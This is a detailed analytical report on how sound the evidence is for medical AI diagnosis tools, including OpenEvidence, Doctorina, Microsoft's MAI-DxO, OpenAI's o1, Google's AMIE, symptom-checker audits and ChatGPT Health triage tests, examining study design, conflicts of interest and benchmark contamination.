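| Source of the clinicians' questions | NYU's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Rated each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
| Matched to specialty | Not reported | Yes |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | Direct software connection |
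| Best rated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

Each study took its questions from users of one of the competing products, and in both cases that type of product performed better. People learn what a tool does well and ask it questions that suit it. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians tended to write short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. The studies also tested different versions of OpenEvidence, as the NYU group last tested it in February and Feng's group used the June version.

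The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because both groups also used HealthBench. Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence's by 14.1 points on accuracy. The NYU group used AI models to mark answers against HealthBench's checklists, and OpenEvidence came well behind. The company complained that these checklists reward style, and Kucharski quotes its example of an answer that lost marks for lacking a particular email header. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to choose between the same pairs of answers without a checklist, the models generally picked the same winner as the physicians. This suggests the checklists hurt OpenEvidence more than the AI markers did, although the change of version could also have contributed.

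Both groups of physicians were also judging by opinion, since nobody had established the right answers to the clinicians' questions beforehand. In half of the comparisons in Feng's study, physicians took no more than about two minutes to read two answers and rate them on five measures. Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers gave similar ratings about three-quarters of the time, but their agreement was much weaker after allowing for chance.

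A third group, which neither OpenEvidence nor NYU had recruited, studied safety. *First, do NOHARM*, a study from Stanford, Harvard and a research network called ARISE, appeared in December 2025 and was updated in July 2026. The researchers used about 1,100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and collected roughly 13,000 physician judgments of how harmful the possible recommendations would be, according to Fortune (2026). Four specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Most of these errors were omissions of something critical.

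This is better evidence for the clinical tools than the study that OpenEvidence commissioned, because the researchers chose the cases and decided how to score them. But it has its own selection problem, because companies decided whether to give the researchers full access, and UpToDate's tool does not appear in the results. The differences between the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, but Doximity, which came first, advertised that it had beaten OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence advertised that it was the AI tool doctors chose most often in another part of the study.

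Nadler told Palmer that he would give researchers access case by case, and only if the company could be "very vocal" about how they should run their tests. He has fair reasons to object to exam questions that some models have memorised. But if companies can choose testers based on their methods, the published results will tend to favour the companies. None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

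### Doctorina's disclosures

Doctorina, made by a company in Cyprus, is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatment. In September 2026 the company's researchers reported that it had named the right condition first in 82.0% of 150 invented cases, compared with 57.0% for eight Polish physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 17.7 to 32.7 percentage points for the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases.

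The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage, as the paper makes clear. Three of the eight were still in training. Each worked through 30 cases by text in a single session of about six hours, or 12 minutes a case, without reference books or other help. They could not perform physical examinations. OpenAI's o3 model played the patients and also supplied the "doctor" part of Doctorina, so communication between the two may have been unusually good.

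The reviewers could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a physician, and one reviewer's rating usually decided the score. Six of the nine authors have ties to the company. Nkansah and colleagues disclose all of this and say they chose their main measure afterwards. The original plan had two main measures, top-1 and top-3 accuracy, but the reviewers had not recorded the data needed to calculate top-3.

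The researchers ran Doctorina on the cases four times. They excluded two runs because the company's development lead said they came from a different version of the software. For their main result, they used whichever of the other two runs had fewer technical failures. That choice made little difference, since Doctorina beat the physicians by 25.0 points in the run they used and 23.7 in the other.

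The general-purpose models' results are a bigger problem for Doctorina. The researchers gave four of these models the same cases and a one-line instruction to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 78.7% right, and the 3.3-point difference from Doctorina could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5 got 74.0% right and had slightly higher ratings than Doctorina for its tests and treatments. So the study gives little reason to think Doctorina's extra software, which coordinates several AI models, made it better than the best general-purpose model. It does suggest that several AI systems can beat unaided physicians at this exercise.

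*Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) reported an earlier comparison against a weaker opponent, GPT-5 with only a basic prompt. On 254 invented cases, Doctorina got the diagnosis right in 91.3% and GPT-5 in 86.6%. But Doctorina averaged nearly 12 exchanges with the simulated patient, while GPT-5 averaged fewer than one because of its basic prompt. GPT-5 relied mostly on the patient's opening words and still came within five points. Doctors connected with the team reviewed the cases and the scoring, and they were not blinded.

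Kozlova and colleagues call the version of GPT-5 they used "deliberately restricted". They state in the abstract that the results do not show that Doctorina is better than a properly set-up GPT-5, works in clinical practice, or is ready for patients. The later paper describes its limitations in the discussion, many pages after the 82% and 57% in the abstract, so a hurried journalist could easily report only those two numbers.

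## How sound is the evidence that the newest systems diagnose better than doctors?

Doctorina's results suggested that several AI systems can beat unaided physicians at diagnosing invented patients. In 2026, two groups made similar claims in *Science* using real illnesses. In April, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that OpenAI's o1 model did better than two senior doctors on the records of emergency patients. In October, Microsoft researchers reported that their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), solved 83% of a set of very difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians. Babylon's critics had asked whether its software had seen the test cases before, who answered for the patients, which doctors it was compared with, who marked the answers, and whether there were enough cases. These questions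 also apply to the new studies.

### How Microsoft turned published cases into consultations

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes clinicopathological conferences, which are reports of doctors working through a puzzling case towards a final diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint that Microsoft first released in June 2025, Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 consecutive conference cases from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step encounters, which they called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench.

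The doctor or program taking the test starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and cloudy patches on his lung scans. The test-taker can ask questions, order tests or name a diagnosis. Naming a diagnosis ends the case, and only that one answer counts. In Babylon's exam exercise, the software had three guesses.

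A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the "gatekeeper". It has the full published case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only when the test-taker asks for it. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In early trials, it answered "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, which hinted that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result instead, without telling the test-taker.

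This was a sensible fix, but it probably makes the cases easier than real ones. Nori and colleagues published a transcript of MAI-DxO working on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. MAI-DxO first proposed an immune condition called IgG4-related disease. When a blood test for it came back normal, it switched to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of white blood cells, which a biopsy and leg X-rays supported. The gatekeeper had invented all three results. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or give an unclear result, but this one came from a model that had been given the diagnosis. A doctor who ordered the same tests would have had the same help, so the invented results favour whoever thinks of the rare disease. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found none that leaked the diagnosis, but they were looking for hints,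 not for unrealistically clear results.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on a scale that physicians wrote. A score of 4 means that the core disease is right and treatment would be largely the same, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. Microsoft's own doctors independently scored 112 of the answers and disagreed with o3 on five, four of which they thought it had scored too strictly. The judges in Babylon's study disagreed far more often. It is not ideal for an OpenAI model to score a system built on OpenAI models, but five disagreements in 112 could not produce a gap of 50 or 60 points between the software and the doctors it was compared with.

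SDBench also estimates the cost of each diagnosis, using $300 per physician visit and an American health system's 2023 price list for tests. This discourages a program from ordering every available scan.

### The simulated panel of doctors

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and steps that has an existing language model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those conditions. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. They debate in text until they agree to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

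Babylon's software chose its questions in a similar way, but used a stored table of probabilities. In MAI-DxO, the language model estimates the probabilities as it goes.

Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning him, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. In MAI-DxO's first round, a panel member called Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that he had been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a few targeted tests confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

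These are the main results from the preprint:

| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The software attempted all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the newest 56. This mismatch did not give the software an advantage, since MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on those 56 cases, slightly higher than on the full set.

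### What the doctors were allowed to use

The 21 physicians practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Together they made 764 diagnoses, and the most accurate physician was right 41% of the time. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced a score of up to 85%, more than four times the physicians' average.

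Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, chatbots or any other online source of medical information, because they could have found the answers online. But looking things up is a normal part of a doctor's work, and it matters most for rare diseases. The researchers also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Hospital doctors can spend days on patients like these.

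The October paper in *Science* included a fairer comparison. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the software scored 83%, physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and physicians without them scored 22%. The references therefore closed nearly a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the software, and reduced the software's advantage from almost four times the doctors' score to 2.3 times. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) used the larger ratio in its headline. A Reuters story published as KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) used the smaller one, in the phrase "more than twice as accurate". Both ratios are correct and use the same score for the software.

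The remaining gap of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance. With 304 cases, the software's score of 83.2% has a confidence interval of about 79% to 87%. Because the doctors could use the internet, some of them might have come across the published answers, a risk that Nori and colleagues had wanted to avoid. If any did, the true gap between doctors and software is larger than 47 points.

Nobody knows how much more of the gap would close if the doctors could also take their time, ask a colleague or refer the patient. Microsoft compared its system only with generalists working alone. A GP who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, who does most of the remaining diagnostic work. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases, and ask whether the proper comparison is with a hospital team. Testing specialists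 would be awkward, because each case needs a different kind. The teams who treated these patients can't serve as the comparison, because their published diagnoses are the answer key and they would score 100% by definition.

Microsoft has a larger ambition, and called its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the study, quotes the company's definition of medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest health systems that humans run today, in both reasoning and coordination. Beating one generalist with a textbook is good evidence of medical knowledge, but falls far short of showing that an AI can outperform a health system.

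### How much the panel adds

Babylon tested a system it had built itself, but much of the credit for MAI-DxO's success belongs to the companies that trained the underlying models. In the October study, Sizov reports, GPT-5 on its own scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, about 43 points ahead of the doctors with references. The simulated panel raised GPT-5's score by about four points, to 83%.

The panel did more to lower costs than to improve accuracy. GPT-5 alone ordered tests worth about $8,400 per case, and adding MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000. In the preprint, too, the panel without a budget significantly lowered o3's costs but did not significantly improve its accuracy. These savings are estimates from a price list, and no hospital has yet saved money this way.

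The panel made a larger difference to weaker models. It raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. More surprisingly, it raised GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5, from 72% to nearly 87%. GPT-5.5 seems unlikely to know less medicine than GPT-5, so its low score when working alone more likely came from the short, plain instructions Microsoft gave the models. If so, some of the 15-point gain reflects weak instructions, and a hospital might get much of the improvement by writing better ones. Kozlova and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared Doctorina with a GPT-5 that had only a basic prompt.

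On the emergency cases, the panel barely changed accuracy or cost. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with and without it. This weakens the case for MAI-DxO as a product but strengthens the case for AI in general, since the result does not depend on one company's design. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, beat the best of the 21 physicians in the preprint while spending slightly less on tests than the average physician.

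### Had the models read the cases?

Coiera's charge that Babylon's software had trained on the test cases was not borne out, but the same charge is more plausible against a language model, because the *New England Journal* cases have been in print for years. They are behind a paywall, but they could still be in a model's training data.

Nori and colleagues checked for memorisation by setting aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO's score did not fall sharply on them, whereas it would have if the system relied mainly on memory. It scored 83.9%, but with only 56 cases the confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%, so the check could easily have missed a small benefit from memorisation.

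That protection weakens with each new model. The 304 cases end in 2025 and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so its training data may include all of them. Its lower score when working alone suggests that it had not memorised the answers, but the plain instructions may have hidden any memorisation.

The October study's second set of cases provides better evidence. It consists of 325 visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess that is available to approved researchers but not on the open web. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases and the physicians scored 46.8%, so memorisation cannot explain most of the software's lead. It may explain a little, because the doctors did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, while the software did 3 points worse. But hospital records are also messier than journal articles, which could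 have the same effect.

### Why the emergency cases are still not a waiting room

One objection that Nori and colleagues had raised about their own work was that the journal cases are rare and puzzling by design, so nobody could tell whether the software would do as well on common illnesses. The emergency cases answer that objection, because they include many common illnesses and the software still led by 33 points.

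All 325 patients in the emergency set were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so the study can't measure false alarms. Nori and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in the journal cases, where no patient was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in a waiting room need admission (an invented figure). The study shows how often the software correctly diagnoses those 30, but not how often it would suspect a serious disease in the other 70 and send them for unnecessary scans.

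Unlike Babylon's study, the benchmark does not score triage. A program may eventually name the right disease but recognise too late that the patient needs immediate help.

The cases are also tidier than real conversations. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, explained to Reuters why exam questions are a poor test. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said. But each SDBench case opens with one. The woman in the published transcript is described as coming in with breathlessness and swelling, yet her opening summary already mentions thickened tissue around the heart and in the back of the abdomen, which nobody could have known without scans. When MAI-DxO asked her to describe her problems in her own words, the gatekeeper's reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows", which is how a doctor would write that she could not breathe when lying flat. Babylon's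 test used GPs reading from scripts as patients, and Microsoft's used a model reading from a case file. In both tests, the patient understood every question and described symptoms in medical terms.

Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to Sizov, patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'. EconoTimes reports that the doctors will make their assessments independently. This is a good design for measuring accuracy, and it would be the first test of how well the software handles what patients actually say. The study can't show whether following the software's advice makes patients healthier, because their doctors will decide the treatment. King told *The Verge* that the study could begin within a couple of months, but Microsoft had given no start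 date when it announced the results.

### OpenAI's o1 on 76 emergency patients

The o1 study's emergency experiment used 76 real patients whom the researchers picked at random from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) suggested diagnoses for each patient at triage, at the first examination by an emergency doctor, and at admission. Each time, they saw only the text that was in the patient's record by then. Two other doctors marked the answers without knowing which came from the model.

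This design avoids several of Babylon's flaws. The cases came from real patients and were not selected to suit the software, and the model had to work with whatever a busy nurse had typed. The patients' records were not public, so the model could not have memorised them.

At triage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the doctors. By the time patients were admitted, the model scored 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

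The model's lead at triage amounts to a modest number of patients. It was right about 51 of the 76, while one doctor was right about 42 and the other about 38. The model scored 12 percentage points higher than the better doctor, but a rough calculation that treats the scores as separate samples gives a range from about 4 points behind to 27 points ahead. All three judged the same patients, so a more careful calculation would narrow that range. Still, one experiment with 76 patients and two doctors is limited evidence about doctors in general. The two doctors differed by 5 points, nearly half the model's lead over the better one.

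The doctors in the comparison were also specialists in internal medicine, who mostly treat patients already in hospital. Emergency physicians might have done better with triage notes, or they might not have tried to name the final diagnosis at all, because their first job is to decide whether the patient has something that could kill them in the next few hours. A model can pass this test by naming a slow-moving disease without making that judgment. Carneiro similarly objected that the model made no live decisions.

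Short news items left out most of this. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported the 67% and 55% but not that the gap narrowed by admission. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, was more careful. It advised doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions, especially early on, when information is limited, until the models have been tested prospectively.

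HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports another study from that April, in which Arya Rao of Harvard and colleagues found that language models were accurate at final diagnosis but much weaker at producing the differential diagnosis, which comes earlier in a consultation. This is consistent with the emergency experiment, where o1 was also less accurate at triage than at admission. It outperformed the doctors at triage because they were less accurate there too. A health service that relied on o1 at triage would still get a wrong diagnosis about a third of the time.

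### The management score and its borrowed doctors

Taken at face value, the model's largest lead over doctors in the o1 study was in deciding what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to start or which test to order, rather than in diagnosis. Its median score on these questions was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources.

However, the doctors did not take part in the new experiment. The researchers gave the model five written cases from earlier research, in which doctors had answered the same questions with or without help from GPT-4, and compared its marks with the doctors' marks. This design, called a historical control, saves money, but the two sides worked at different times and under different conditions. The doctors typed their answers during a timed session. The graders also knew that the new answers came from a model, because the doctors' answers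 had already been marked.

The marking scheme probably also favoured the model. It awarded points for each item experts thought a good answer should include. A doctor who writes "start antibiotics and admit" may intend to check the patient's allergies and kidney function but gets no points for those checks, whereas a language model tends to write them down. So a score of 34% does not mean that doctors mismanage two patients out of three.

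Five cases are also very few, however many doctors answered them. If one case suited the model particularly well, it would supply a fifth of the evidence. GPT-4 scored 42% on the same cases, so o1 was a large improvement on its predecessor. That comparison is fairer than the one with doctors because both models write at length. To know how far ahead of doctors o1 was, the researchers would have needed to give new cases to o1 and to doctors, and have someone mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

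Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did not claim that the model was ready to manage patients, and they called for trials in real clinical settings. The title of the 2024 version, which began with "Superhuman performance", was much bolder. The work was largely independent of OpenAI, since university and hospital researchers ran it, but Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-wrote both the 2024 version and the MAI-DxO preprint.

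The model is also old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and had moved on to GPT-5.5 by the time *Science* published the study. A newer model would probably do better on the same 76 patients, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Google's AMIE

Google's AMIE is the only one of these three systems that researchers have tested in conversation with real patients. According to Nori and colleagues, an early study gave AMIE all the details of each *New England Journal* case at once and let it list ten diagnoses, and a later one assessed qualities such as empathy in conversation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then had it interview 100 patients before their clinic appointments, with the results described earlier. In October 2026 Google published a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess in *The Lancet*, in which doctors supervised AMIE's conversations as they happened, according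 to Sizov. The hospital and design match those of the 100-patient study, so this is probably the same study in its journal version. Sizov also links to a June 2026 report that AMIE had beaten doctors on key tasks in managing disease, but those tasks were simulated. The study with real patients gave a weaker result than either *Science* paper suggests, but it was a much harder test.

### Which of Babylon's flaws remain

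For a written case, the evidence is now strong that the best language models name the disease more often than a general physician working alone. Babylon's study could not have established that even for its own vignettes. The newer studies differ from it, and from each other, in the following ways:

| | Babylon (2018) | MAI-DxO (2025–26) | o1 emergency experiment (2026) | AMIE clinic study (2026) |
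|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 invented | 304 published and 325 from emergency records | 76 from emergency records | 100 people with appointments |
| Source of the symptoms | GPs with scripts | A language model with the case file | Hospital notes | The patients |
| Doctors | 7 locum GPs | Generalists working alone | 2 attending physicians | The patients' own clinicians, who saw AMIE's suggestions |
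| Marking | One outside doctor and Babylon's GPs | A language model, which company doctors checked | Doctors who did not know the source | Assessors who did not know the source |
| In charge | Babylon | Microsoft | University and hospital researchers | Google and the hospital |

Microsoft's study avoids Babylon's problem of small numbers. Its system's lead over the doctors would pass any reasonable statistical test, and removing one weak doctor would not change the result. The study also required a single answer and used cases that nobody had trimmed to fit the software. The o1 study improved on the choice of cases by using real patients selected at random, but it included only 76 patients and two doctors, so it has the same problem of small numbers as Babylon's.

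The comparison with doctors has improved only partly. Microsoft addressed the most obvious complaint about its first test by letting doctors use references in the second. The new result made its headline claim less impressive, and few companies have published such a result about their own systems. No one has yet compared these systems with the specialists who would normally see such patients, or with generalists who can consult them.

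The most important flaw in Babylon's test was that doctors, not patients, supplied the symptoms, and both *Science* studies share it. In Microsoft's benchmark, a model answers questions in clinical language. In the o1 experiment, a nurse or doctor had already questioned the patient and written down what seemed to matter. Bean and colleagues' experiment with members of the public showed how much accuracy can be lost when laypeople supply the symptoms. AMIE's developers addressed this problem directly, but they had doctors supervise and excluded emergencies.

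Microsoft also wrote the benchmark, built the system, recruited the doctors and employed the people who checked the marking, much as Babylon had. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* reports that the company plans to give the benchmark to other researchers, who could then test their own systems and doctors on it. That would be much better than in 2018, when outsiders had to work from percentages in a table.

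Almost all of the real patients come from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Harvard teaching hospital with detailed electronic notes. It supplied the 76 emergency records, the 100 AMIE patients and the MIMIC-IV-ED database, and it will host the planned MAI-DxO study. A model that does well with those notes may do worse in a rural clinic that records a visit in a single line.

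## How accurate are these tools when outsiders choose the cases and patients type the symptoms?

Both *Science* studies gave their AI a clinician's account of the patient, and in Babylon's test doctors answered for the patients. Someone at home with chest pain has to describe it without a clinician's help. To test how well a tool would serve that person, researchers with no stake in it have to choose the cases, and people without medical training have to describe the symptoms. Outsiders started choosing the cases in 2015, but tests in which laypeople typed the symptoms came much later.

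### The symptom-checker audits

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 websites and apps on 45 vignettes. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 needed a doctor less urgently, and 15 were complaints people could treat at home. The cases came from textbooks and similar sources, two physicians decided the right level of care for each, and a researcher typed them in. Most later audits copied this method, which is described in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*.

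The tools put the right condition first in 34% of attempts and listed it among their top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right 57% of the time overall, 80% for emergencies and 33% for complaints that needed no doctor, so most of them erred on the side of caution.

For *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021), Ceney, Tolond and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes and had a researcher with no clinical training enter them. The tools put the right condition first in 37.7% of cases on average, ranging from 22% for the worst to 72% for the best. With a spread that wide, the average is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular app.

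*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up five years after the first audit, found no improvement. The median app gave the right triage advice in about 56% of cases, compared with 59% in 2015. The apps had also become less cautious and missed more than 40% of emergencies. Wallace and colleagues reviewed 48 tools and found triage accuracy between 49% and 90%. Some of that variation must be due to chance, because the studies used as few as 27 patients or vignettes.

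People without any tool do about as well as the median app. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases.

### Ada's comparison of eight apps and seven GPs

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions and urgency advice?* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight apps with seven GPs on 200 vignettes. Ada Health, the Berlin company behind one of the apps, designed the study, and the authors had worked for Ada or held shares in it. Ada's app had the right condition in its top three in 70.5% of cases. The GPs averaged 82.1%, and the other apps scored between 23.5% and 43%.

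Several apps refused some cases, for instance because they did not cover that type of patient or condition. Babylon's app suggested a condition in only 51.5% of the vignettes. Gilbert and colleagues counted refusals as misses in their main comparison, which gave Babylon a top-three score of 32.0%. Of the 103 cases it answered, Babylon got 64 right, or 62%. Ada's app answered nearly every case, so excluding refusals barely changes its score, and its lead over Babylon falls from 38.5 points to about nine.

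Counting refusals as misses makes sense if the question is how useful an app is to anyone who happens to open it. But this rule also most favours an app with wide coverage, and the company with the widest coverage designed the study. Declining to guess about a patient the app wasn't built for may also be the safest response. Gilbert and colleagues published both the refusals and the scores, so readers can recalculate the results.

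The triage figures cover only the cases in which an app gave advice. Ada's advice was safe in 97.0% of these, the same as the GPs' average, and Babylon's was safe in 95.1%. But advice can be safe because it is overcautious. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools tested on real patients, cites a study in which Ada over-triaged 57.1% of cases. The other tool in that study over-triaged 29% but under-triaged 17.2% of 877 assessments.

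Across the reviewed studies, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. No study attributed a serious injury to a tool. These results are better than the vignette audits might suggest, but the studies were small and would miss rare serious injuries.

Hamish Fraser, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about Babylon, later studied a symptom checker used by emergency-department patients. Millions of people were using such tools by then, but in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) noted that there was little evidence of how accurate they were when people with urgent conditions used them on their own.

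### What happened when the public used chatbots

Bean and colleagues tested chatbots by having participants type the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The 1,298 participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who mostly used a web search or their own knowledge.

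The researchers, mostly at Oxford, also gave each model the full scenario with no human involved. Comparing the two set-ups shows where information was lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
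| Model alone recommends the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average the models lost about 26 points because they had to rely on what the participants told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out important facts, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a good answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

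Accuracy fell by about another 34 points after the model had mentioned a right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then gave their own answers, and 38.7% of the conditions they named were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well, so most people evidently couldn't tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

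A little under half of the participants without an assigned chatbot named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the chatbot users (an odds ratio of 1.76). The groups did equally badly at choosing what to do. About 43% picked the right course of action, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Part of the 60-point gap arose because the test was easy for the models alone, which received a scenario in which doctors had already assembled the relevant facts. The gap in choosing a course of action is much smaller because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. The participants, who earned £2.25 each, also had less reason to keep asking questions than people with real symptoms.

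The usual chatbot tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to that of the real participants.

Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that OpenAI said the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. All three models do date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical tests, but doubt that users would necessarily get better results.

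Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing". In the Oxford experiment, the advice was no better than an ordinary web search, although people who can't search well or can't see a doctor may benefit more from it.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests. They entered every version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care.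 Three physicians had set the right answers, on a scale from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), the result that made headlines. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed no doctor, mostly by suggesting an appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one of these cases, the chatbot's explanation mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, then that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot got all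 128 responses right. Including those responses lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. The 51.6% rate therefore applies to two conditions that are dangerous because of how they may develop over the next few hours, not to emergencies in general.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer a single message by picking one letter, without asking any questions. OpenAI added that ChatGPT Health was available only to a limited number of users while the company worked on safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the number of users in the millions.

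### Does the format explain the errors?

Enrico Coiera, who had criticized Babylon's study in 2018, helped check the Mount Sinai study. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the Mount Sinai vignettes. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. A doctor checked that the versions in patients' words kept the same facts.

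| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

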